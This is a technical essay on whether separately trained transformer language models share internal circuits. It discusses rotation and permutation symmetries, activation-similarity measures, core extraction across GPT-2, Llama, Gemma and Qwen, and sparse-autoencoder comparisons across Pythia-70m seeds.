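# Whether different transformer language models share internal circuits: the same computation versus the same coordinates

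## What two models can share, and why their internal coordinates differ

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how such a network computes its predictions by dividing it into small components and tracing what each one contributes. They mainly study circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that causally produces the model's behaviour on some task. Researchers usually work out a circuit in one model, often a small one, so it matters whether other models contain it too. Universality is the hypothesis that different models trained on similar data learn the same circuits and the same features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is an animal", that a model's activations encode. Rai, Zhou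 and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if the hypothesis is false, every model needs separate work on every task.

Suppose two models from different developers both complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", but their weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers each computes while it processes the prompt) look unrelated. Both models might retrieve a fact about France in a middle layer and carry it to the last word. Or one might do that while the other relies on how often the words occur together. A third possibility is that both retrieve the fact but each represents it along a different direction in its activations, so a researcher who compares the activations number by number finds no match. Whether the models share a circuit in this third case depends on whether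 the definition of a circuit includes those directions or only the computation.

The two models may come from different families, or they may differ only in their seed, the random starting point of the training run. A family, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma, is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe. Researchers disagree about what the two models have in common. Some hold that they run the same computation in different coordinates. Others hold that different families have different circuits, or that models share only the order in which their stages matter. A more sceptical view is that a model has no single circuit for a task, so the comparison has no definite answer.

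### The parts of a transformer, and how to test them

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Its layers add to this vector and never replace it. If $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the output of that layer's attention and $f^{l}$ the output of its feed-forward part, then

$$h^{l}=h^{l-1}+a^{l}+f^{l}.$$

This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through one matrix and writes back through another. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, the stream is 512 numbers wide and passes through six layers.

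An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" vector from the present position with a "key" vector from that token's position. It then uses the scores to take a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions, and adds a projection of the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a fixed function to each entry separately. One such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP then projects the list back down. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron.

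One well-known circuit needs only two heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model later reaches a second "D". An early head has marked the position of "urs" with the information that "D" came before it. A later head, called the induction head, attends to the position marked as following "D" and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

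To find a circuit, researchers have to intervene on the model, because a part can carry information that nothing downstream uses. Ablation replaces a part's output with another value to remove its contribution, then measures how much the behaviour suffers. Replacing the output with zeros or with its average can push the network into states that never occurred in training. For example, if a head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real output falls. Using the part's output from another prompt avoids this problem.

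Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a different prompt. A researcher runs the model on the France prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital city of Italy is" with one component's activation taken from the France run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the shift by the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities), so that a component that raises both equally scores zero. Ablation finds components that a behaviour needs, while patching in this direction finds components that are sufficient, to some degree, to restore it. A transplant is activation patching with a stored state from a different model, and it works only if the receiving model can use that state's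 coordinates.

### Four levels of sameness

The weakest thing two models can share is behaviour, meaning that their outputs match over a large set of inputs and not just on a single prompt. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, requires an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, below 0.0001.

Two models encode the same information when a researcher can read the same facts from the activations of both. But a model may not use the information it encodes. For example, it might clearly represent the country named in a sentence and still compute its answer without using that representation.

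Sameness of causal roles is a stricter condition. Corresponding parts must do corresponding work in the same order, for example identifying the country, then retrieving its capital, then moving the result to the last position. A model's causal hierarchy is the order in which its parts or stages matter for a task and feed one another. (The term here does not refer to Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual.) McCann separates two ways models with identical behaviour can differ at this level. Their pathways may differ, or the pathways may agree but one model keeps a redundant copy of a signal, so an ablation that severely impairs the other model barely affects it. McCann wrote a separate test for each, but in comparisons between seeds both reduced in practice to the same measurement, the effect of ablating whole components.

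The most demanding level is sameness of axes or parts. At this level, the fifth head of layer three does the same job in both models, and the seventeenth number in the residual stream means the same thing in both. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that this easily fails even when two models compute exactly the same function, because coordinate 17 of one can equal minus coordinate 203 of the other. A neuron then can't be identified by its position until someone fixes a frame of reference.

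Two models have coordinate-frame similarity when they agree axis by axis or part by part, with no fitted map between them. They have population-level similarity when whole sets of units encode similar information and play similar causal roles, regardless of which axes are involved. ("Population" here means the units inside a model, as in neuroscience, not a collection of models.) Both differ from similar geometry, which is a similar pattern of distances between activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites a case in which recurrent networks with different architectures performed a task using similar algorithms but had different geometry.

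### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so differences between two models' weights don't always reflect differences in what they compute. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The output stays the same because the layer sums its neurons' contributions. The neurons in each MLP can be reordered independently of those in other MLPs, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes. Attention heads within a layer can also be swapped, because the layer's output is a sum over heads.

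Inside a head there is more room. The attention scores depend on the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ only through their product. For token vectors $X$ and any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(XW_QM)(XW_KM^{-\top})^{\top}=XW_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top}=XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top},$$

so one can rotate the head's internal space, or even stretch it, and get the same scores. The value and output matrices have a matching freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds a restriction for models with rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE turns queries and keys through angles that depend on the token's position, and $M$ then has to be compatible with those turns.

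MLP neurons can't be mixed this freely, because the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately. For two neurons with values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the neurons first doesn't change the result, since ReLU turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0). Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore class GELU, a smoother activation function, as permitting only permutations (reorderings) of the neurons. ReLU also permits multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

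No such curve acts on the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues concluded that rotating the stream does not change the model's behaviour, provided every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. They describe the stream as having no "privileged basis". *ARO* (2026) makes explicit that the rotation must be the same from the embedding matrix through all the layers to the output matrix. This is because every layer adds to the same running total, and the terms of a sum must use the same axes.

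Normalisation limits which rotations leave a model's outputs unchanged. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other models apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the stream, dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplying each axis by a learned number, its gain. A rotation doesn't change the size, but the gains belong to particular axes. Sweeney proves that, with distinct gains left in place, the only rotations or reflections that preserve the outputs are signed permutations, which reorder the axes and flip the signs of some of them. A stream of width $d$ still allows $2^d d!$ versions of one model. In Sweeney's tests on real models, permitted relabelings of seven architectures shifted the outputs by about 0.0001 at most, while independent sign flips in GPT-2, whose normalisation does not permit them, shifted the outputs by more than 100.

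Folding the gains into the weight matrices that come next restores full freedom of rotation without changing the function the model computes. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average across axes, and Theus and colleagues show how to absorb that step into neighbouring matrices too.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, gave a working model a version of RMSNorm with one gain for all axes and multiplied a random rotation into its weights. The loss, about 3.02 at baseline, changed by much less than the difference between two seeds. However, training does not treat all axes alike. In a 200-million-parameter model with a stream of 1,280 axes, a typical layer had 20 to 60 axes with extreme values, and the heavy tails in the activation distribution disappeared when the researchers viewed the same activations in a randomly rotated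 frame. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so works axis by axis. Models with a different fixed rotation at every read and write trained just as well, so the preference for certain axes looks like a by-product of training that the computation does not need.

Setting aside the effect of Adam, the symmetry explains why models trained from two different seeds should end up with different coordinate frames. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that when gradient descent starts from rotationally symmetric random weights, applying a fixed rotation to the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. Training therefore favours no direction, and only the random start determines the frame. McCann's measurements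 on Pythia seeds fit this explanation.

All these symmetries relate different ways of writing the same function, but two separately trained models never compute exactly the same function. We therefore have to measure whether a rotation aligns them, even roughly. Results from Theus and colleagues suggest that it sometimes will. They aligned independently trained GPT-2 models using permutations of neurons and heads and one rotation of the residual stream, and could then interpolate linearly between the two sets of weights with little or no extra loss. With permutations alone, the loss often rises partway between them.

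### A two-dimensional example

Suppose model A's internal state is a pair of numbers, and A stores a yes-or-no fact on the first axis, with (1, 0) for yes and (0, 0) for no. A later layer reads the fact by taking the dot product of the state and the weights $w_A=(1,0)$, which gives 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Model B is A rotated by 90 degrees. With states written as rows,

$$h_B=h_AR,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

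so that (1, 0) in A becomes (0, 1) in B. B's later layer has rotated weights to match, $w_B=(0,1)$, and reads the second axis. The two models give the same answer on every input.

Transplanting A's "yes" state into B unchanged gives a reading of (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0, which B treats as "no". Rotating the state first gives (0, 1)·(0, 1) = 1. A researcher who tried only the raw transplant would wrongly conclude that the models do not share the computation. Comparing the models axis by axis leads to the same error, because A's first axis varies with the fact while B's first axis stays at zero. Comparing distances shows no difference, because "yes" and "no" lie 1 apart in both models.

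Distances can also make two models look more alike than they are. A model C could have exactly the same states as B but an output layer that ignores them and gets the answer from another token position. B and C would look identical under any score that compares only the states, but ablating the second axis would make B fail and leave C's answers unchanged.

### Measures of similarity between activations

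Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations from two models on the same inputs, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from each column. The Procrustes rotation is the rotation or reflection that brings one table closest to the other:

$$R^{*}=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an exact solution. Take the singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and then $R^{*}=UV^{\top}$. The mismatch that remains is the Procrustes distance, which ignores the choice of axes and counts everything else, including overall scale. In the example above, the fit finds a map that carries (1, 0) to (0, 1). It cannot tell the quarter turn from a reflection that swaps the two axes, since the data vary along only one line. Real fits run the same risk when the inputs exercise only part of the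 space.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids fitting a map:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Kornblith and colleagues explain CKA as a comparison of two similarity tables. Each table contains one model's inner products between every pair of inputs, and CKA measures how closely the two tables agree. A score of 1 means that they match up to overall scale, and models A and B score exactly 1. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but counts the relative strength of directions. Suppose one model stores two unrelated facts at equal strength and another stores the first fact ten times as strongly as the second. Both facts are fully readable in both models, yet CKA drops to about 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated and redundant features can lower CKA in the same way, so a low score does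 not prove that two models encode different things. A high score does not prove that they encode the same things either, since a few directions with large variance can dominate it. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which uses CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted combinations of units in each model that correlate best with each other. Its result doesn't change under any invertible linear mixing of a model's units, even if the mixing changes how strong each direction is. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a model has at least as many units as there are inputs, any similarity index with this property gives the same score to every full-rank table of activations. With 500 prompts and 512 units, random noise would score the same as a trained model.

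The mutual nearest-neighbour score asks, for each of $m$ inputs, how many of its $k$ closest neighbours in model A are also among its $k$ closest in model B:

$$s=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\right|.$$

The mutual nearest-neighbor score ignores exact distances and the large-scale layout, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) adopted it after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models. The choice of $k$, the number of neighbors compared, matters because the score rises to 1 for any pair of models as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set.

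| Measure | Rotation | Overall scale | Stretching and mixing of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | ignored | counted | counted |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counted |
| Canonical correlation | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | ignored | ignored | counted if it changes which inputs are neighbours |

All four measure population-level agreement in what activations encode, and none would distinguish B from C. Unrelated models have no fixed score on any of them, so each measure needs a chance baseline.

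### Where the universality hypothesis came from

The idea that separately trained networks share features is older than research on transformer circuits. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks of the same design from different seeds, with almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%), and paired each unit in one network with its best-correlated partner in another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features seemed to form in only one network. Groups of units spanned the same small subspaces in different networks, but the individual axes within those subspaces differed. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to circuits, claiming that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the claim speculative and their evidence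 anecdotal, because it consisted of a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that recur across vision networks. They wrote that a proper demonstration would find matching features over several layers of several models and show that the same weights connect them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformer language models over the course of training, with more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They found that induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. Their evidence that these heads drive in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer, is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current one last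 time and raises that token's probability. A head in any position, writing along any direction, can meet that definition, so the finding supports a shared causal role but doesn't show whether the models share coordinates.

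## The case that models run the same computation in rotated coordinates

A language model's training loss depends only on its outputs, and a suitable rotation of the residual stream leaves those outputs unchanged. Some researchers therefore argue that training determines the computation but leaves the choice of axes to chance. On this view, two models that behave alike run the same computation in different coordinates, so a description of what a particular neuron or direction does in one of them is partly a description of an accident of that training run. A better explanation would use only quantities that stay the same when the axes change.

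Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, puts the premise as "Training selects for behavior, not circuitry". The premise alone doesn't show that behaviour determines the computation, even up to coordinates. For linear systems, however, there is a theorem that does. Take a system whose hidden state $x$ responds to an input $u$ and produces an output $y$:

$$\dot{x}=Ax+Bu,\qquad y=Cx.$$

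Replacing $(A,B,C)$ with $(VAV^{-1},VB,CV^{-1})$, for any invertible $V$, changes the coordinates of the hidden state but not the outputs. A system may also contain state that the input never affects or that never affects the output. Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that removing this state leaves the smallest system with the same behaviour, which is unique up to a change of coordinates. The eigenvalues of $A$ are therefore the same in every such system.

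No such theorem covers transformers, which are not linear. Schiffman built a method to test empirically whether two transformers perform the same computation in different coordinates.

### Algorithmic Core Extraction

The method searches a trained transformer for directions in activation space that both vary with the input and affect the output. This is somewhat like finding Kalman's smallest system.

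The first step is to run the model on $N$ inputs, record the activation vector at one layer, and subtract the mean. This gives a table $H$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the width of the stream. The researcher then chooses $K$ outputs that matter for the task. For each input, the Jacobian lists how much each of those outputs would change if each coordinate of the activation changed slightly. Stacking the Jacobians gives a table $J$ with $NK$ rows and $D$ columns. The next step is a singular value decomposition of the product:

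$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $HJ^{\top}$ is the dot product of one input's activation with the gradient of one output. A direction contributes to this matrix only if activations vary along it and the output is sensitive to it. The singular values rank the contributing directions by variation and sensitivity combined.

The researcher keeps the first $r$ columns of $U$, written $U_r$, and maps them back into activation space as $H^{\top}U_r$. The columns of this matrix span the core. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the core, the matrix $P=QQ^{\top}$ projects any activation onto it.

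None of this depends on the choice of axes. If a model is rotated by $R$, then $H$ becomes $HR$ and $J$ becomes $JR$, and their product $HRR^{\top}J^{\top}$ is still $HJ^{\top}$. Two models that were exact rotations of each other would therefore have the same singular values, and rotating the core of one would give the core of the other.

Two ablations test whether the model uses the core. The first replaces the activation $h$ with $Ph$, which keeps only the core. If performance is preserved, the core is sufficient. The second removes the core by replacing $h$ with $h-Ph$, and a fall to chance performance shows that the core is necessary. A third intervention, the flip, replaces $h$ with $h-2P(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation. This reflects the core component of the activation about its mean and should reverse the model's answer. The extraction does not use ablation results, although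 Schiffman used ablations to choose $r$ on some tasks.

The last step describes how the state inside the core changes. With core coordinates $z=Q^{\top}h$, a least-squares fit finds the matrix $A$ for which $z_{t+1}\approx Az_t$. A change of coordinates turns $A$ into $VAV^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so one can compare the eigenvalues of two models without aligning the models first.

### Small transformers with known solutions

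Schiffman first tried this on a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain has four symbols arranged in a ring, and at each step it repeats its current symbol with probability 0.75 or moves to the next with probability 0.25. The matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues 1, 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The eigenvalue 1 reflects only that probabilities sum to one.

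Three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional streams learned to predict the chain from different seeds. Each had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 0.748, the same as for the whole model, and removing it reduced accuracy to 0.24 to 0.26, about the 0.25 expected from guessing. The cores were nearly at right angles to one another. Their projectors overlapped by about 0.03, where 1 means the same subspace. Random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64 (0.047) on average, so the cores were no more aligned than chance. Their contents still matched, with canonical correlations between the cores of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96, and the fitted operators had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.48 to 0.51.

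The correlations need a baseline, because with twelve seeds Schiffman found that even random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two canonical correlations. Only the third clearly separated the cores (0.95) from cores extracted from untrained models (0.45) and random subspaces (0.16). As another control, Schiffman searched the full activations for the three directions that correlated best across seeds. These directions were highly correlated but neither sufficient nor necessary, so correlation between models is a poor guide to what either model uses.

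The matching eigenvalues are not very surprising. To predict this chain, a model needs only the current symbol, and the four symbols span three dimensions once the mean is subtracted. Regressing the next state on the present one will recover the chain's eigenvalues from any state that encodes the current symbol, because the data determine how one symbol follows another. The experiment shows that the seeds encode the same variable along unrelated directions and depend on it. But with one layer and one variable, they had hardly any other computation to learn.

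A network can do modular addition in more than one way. Three two-layer transformers, trained from different seeds, learned to add two numbers modulo 53 from half of the 2,809 possible pairs. They memorised the training pairs first and generalised abruptly later, a pattern known as grokking. Networks can solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle, so that adding 1 is always the same rotation. Schiffman fitted an operator that maps the average core state for each answer $c$ to the one for $c+1$, and found eigenvalues near the unit circle, as such rotations would produce. An eigenvalue with angle $2\pi k/53$ corresponds to a circle on which successive numbers sit $k$ places apart. Because 53 is prime, every $k$ from 1 to 52 works. Since $k$ and $53-k$ differ only in direction, there are 26 possible frequencies, and the three models used different ones.

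This is awkward for the strict form of the position, because the eigenvalues differ between these seeds and no rotation of the residual stream can change an eigenvalue. The models are alike at a more abstract level, in that they all add by rotating points around circles. A defender can reply that the frequencies are interchangeable, since multiplying every number by a fixed $k$ modulo 53 preserves addition. I think that reply is fair for arithmetic, but it relies on a symmetry of the task, and nobody has worked out which symmetries English has.

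The cores also grew after grokking, as the same computation spread over more frequencies, but only if weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) was left on. By epoch 2,000 with weight decay on, about 10 dimensions were enough to perform the task, but 18 had to be removed before the model lost the ability to do it. Two models may therefore have cores of different sizes just because their training stopped at different points.

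### Grammatical number in six pretrained models

The larger tests used six models from four families: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In the first test, each model had to choose a verb for prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. The target output was the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".

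In every model, a single axis in a late layer passed the tests. Schiffman scored them by AUC, the probability that the model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a random plural prompt than after a random singular one. An AUC of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means chance and 0 means complete reversal. Keeping only the axis gave at least 0.91, and flipping it gave 0.10 or less. Removing it gave 0.25 or less, well below chance, perhaps because the rest of the state still encoded whether the nearer noun was singular or plural. On "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it during free generation produced text such as "all men is created equal".

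Schiffman measured each prompt's position along each model's axis and correlated these positions between models. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. They stayed positive after he removed what the grammatical number of the two nouns could explain.

A shared axis is almost inevitable for a variable with two values, though. Two models that usually pick the right verb will put singular and plural prompts towards opposite ends of whatever direction drives the choice. Aligning two one-dimensional cores only requires choosing a sign, so there is no rotation to test. The axes were also close to the output, at layer 28 of 32 in Llama and at the last layer in Gemma-2 and GPT-2 Large, where models with similar behaviour have to express similar preferences. In GPT-2 Large, the map from the chosen state to the logits is linear, so every prompt has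 the same gradient and the method can return only one direction.

Schiffman partly answers this with results from the other five models. Some nonlinear processing remains after the chosen layer in those models, so each prompt contributes its own gradient and the core could have had many dimensions. But the second direction had at most 1/40 of the first one's energy (its squared singular value). In GPT-2 Large one layer earlier, where the map is nonlinear, the ratio was about 1 to 2,500. The direction suggested by the output weights alone was sufficient but not necessary, so the axis is not just a copy of those weights.

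The core axis is, however, nearly the same as a direction researchers already knew how to find. Subtracting the average singular state from the average plural state gives a steering vector, which can be added to activations to change behaviour. Its cosine similarity with the core axis was 0.92, and Schiffman proves that the two coincide for a binary task with a linear least-squares readout. The agreement result therefore amounts to showing that in all six models the average singular and plural states differ along a direction that controls the verb. This is a real similarity, but models that compute the subject's number in different ways could also share it.

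### Two linked cores for indirect object identification

A harder test uses a task that takes several steps. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect that John appears twice and then predict "Mary". Researchers had already traced attention-head circuits for this task in GPT-2 Small and Medium. Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, which changes the correct answer.

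A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was enough to preserve the behaviour and reverse it. Removing that core had little effect in most of the models, so other parts of the state also carried the answer. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the repeated name (a quarter to half of the way through the layers) and one at the final token (about three-quarters of the way through or later). Pairs with 6 to 51 dimensions in total were enough to preserve the behaviour and reverse it, and pairs that were also necessary for it had 16 to 143. On sentence frames and names not used for extraction, keeping the larger pair gave an AUC above 0.99, flipping either core gave less than 0.07, and removing both gave 0.53 to 0.69. On the prompts used for extraction, removing random subspaces of the same size left the AUC at 0.98 or higher.

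The two cores make it possible to ask how one stage feeds the next. If $z_S$ is the state of the core at the repeated name and $z_E$ the state at the final token, a least-squares fit gives

$$\hat z_E=\bar z_E+A\,(z_S-\bar z_S),$$

where the bars mark averages. Schiffman fitted $A$ to ordinary activations, without any intervention. He then swapped the state of the first core for the one from the partner prompt, and $A$ predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second core. An $A$ fitted on shuffled pairs predicted about none of it.

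He then carried the operator between models. The cores have different sizes in different models, so a rotation can't connect them, and he fitted linear maps instead. In effect, the map $M_S$ takes the target model's first core into the source's, and $M_E$ takes the source's second core into the target's. The carried operator is then

$$A_{\text{carried}}=M_E\,A_{\text{source}}\,M_S.$$

Schiffman fitted the maps on half of 652 shared prompt pairs and tested the predictions on the other half. Across all 30 ordered pairs of models, operators carried over from the source model predicted 60% of the change in the target's second core. The target's own operator predicted 77%, and the carried operators predicted about zero when he shuffled the alignment.

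| Target model | Target's own operator | Average of the operators carried from the other five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Large | 74% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 51% |

GPT-2 Small raises the average. Its second core has only two dimensions, while the other models' have 35 to 79. Without GPT-2 Small, the figures are about 55% and 76%. They are also high partly because swapping the names always moves the second core in roughly the same direction. A carried operator removed 49% of the error left by a prediction that uses one fixed direction, and the target's own operator removed 69%.

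This is the best cross-family evidence for the position, because it concerns a relation between two stages and covers many dimensions. However, the maps and the operator are all regressions between states that depend on the same prompts. If the source's cores encode the same facts about each prompt as the target's do, then going from target to source and back could reproduce much of the target's own regression, whatever mechanism the source uses to get from one core to the other. Shuffling the prompts doesn't rule this out, because it also destroys the shared information. A sharper control would keep the procedure but take the source operator from a model known to solve the task differently. The swaps also took place inside the target model, and no state from one model entered the running computation of another.

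### Sparse autoencoders and the seeds of Pythia-70m

McCann tested this claim by comparing the whole residual streams of models that shared an architecture but were trained from different random seeds. Such models have streams of equal width, so a pure rotation between them is possible. The test covered two architectures. The first was a two-layer toy model with about 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream. Its inputs were sequences of three kinds of bracket, and its outputs were the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. The second was Pythia-70m, for which nine independently trained seeds are public.

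His main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct an activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder holds one direction, or column, for each feature, and adds up the columns of the active features to rebuild the activation. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation, and negative for one that does worse than that.

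Researchers often judge whether two models have the same features by comparing the decoder columns of their SAEs. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another seed. By this measure, the seeds had learned nearly the same dictionary. At the toy model's late sites, at least 98% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% did, and the average best similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

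Then he applied one seed's SAE to another seed's activations. In Pythia, average explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 and was negative at every site from the output of the third layer onward. Fitting one Procrustes rotation between the two seeds' activations at each site, using a single batch of text, restored explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the toy model, the rotation restored it to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own seed.

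McCann concludes that the decoder columns agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. This explains the failed reconstruction but makes the matching columns harder to explain. The decoder writes into the same space the encoder reads from, so if one seed's activations are a randomly rotated version of the other's, an SAE trained on them should have randomly rotated columns too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 4,096 others has a cosine of less than 0.2, far below 0.9.

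Other work makes the figure look even stranger, since it would be odd for SAEs trained on different models to agree more closely than SAEs trained on the same one. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs from three seeds on the activations of a single Pythia-70m model. At best, about 64% of features had a match above 0.7 in both other runs. When they rotated one dictionary at random, no pair of features reached 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, under a stricter rule that also required the encoder directions to match.

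The 98% may arise because McCann's SAEs started from identical random decoder weights and kept much of them through training. In that case it would measure a shared starting point and provide little evidence about the language models. Repeating the comparison with a different random start for each SAE would test this. The negative reconstruction scores would be unaffected, because they come from applying a single SAE to two sets of activations.

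### The test for a random rotation

If training leaves the axes entirely to chance, the rotation between two seeds should look like a draw from the uniform distribution over all rotations, which mathematicians call Haar measure. McCann checked this in three ways. The first was the distance between the fitted rotation $R$ and the identity matrix $I$, which stands for no rotation at all:

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

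The trace of a uniformly random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for a 512-dimensional stream. The average over 56 fits was 31.99.

The second check used the eigenvalues of $R$, which lie on the unit circle. For a random rotation in many dimensions, their angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no difference between the angles for the fitted rotations and those for random ones (gap = 0.0027, p = 1.000).

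Merely reordering the axes could pass both checks. For example, a permutation that moves all 512 axes around one cycle is exactly 32 away from the identity, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. So McCann also looked for the permutation nearest to each $R$. It was about 29.6 away, the same distance as between a random matrix and its nearest permutation. The frames of the two seeds therefore differ by much more than the order of their axes.

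A random-looking $R$ is evidence only about the seeds' axes. The Procrustes formula returns a rotation for any data, so two unrelated sets of activations would also yield a random-looking $R$. Evidence that the seeds share a computation has to come from how well things work after the rotation.

In the toy model, McCann fed the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance. For the rotated activations of another seed, it explained 0.976 to 0.990. Good reconstruction after rotation therefore shows mainly that the two seeds' activations have similar covariance once aligned, which is a much weaker property than having the same features.

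A more direct test checks whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's firing in the two seeds rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the site. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. The rotation clearly recovers some agreement that the raw comparison misses, but most of the agreement expected from a rotated copy is still missing.

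Comparisons of model weights provide separate evidence. When Theus and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two small GPT-2-style models, the extra loss peaked at 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with learned permutations only, and 0.41 when they also rotated the residual stream. The rotation they found by matching weights had eigenvalue angles spread roughly evenly around the circle, much as in Pythia. Their test is stricter than McCann's in one respect, because they fitted a single rotation for the whole model while he fitted a new one at each site. The remaining 0.41 means alignment left some difference between the two models.

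### What a rotation leaves unexplained

All of this rotation evidence comes from comparing models that share an architecture, and the largest of McCann's models has about 70 million parameters. McCann predicts in the essay *Features of SAEs are universal* that the result will hold above 10 billion parameters, and says that finding a pair of large models for which rotation doesn't improve reconstruction would refute the prediction. Even if the prediction is right, it would only cover models of the same design trained from different random seeds. Models from different families usually differ in width and tokenizer, and the map between them has to be more flexible than a rotation.

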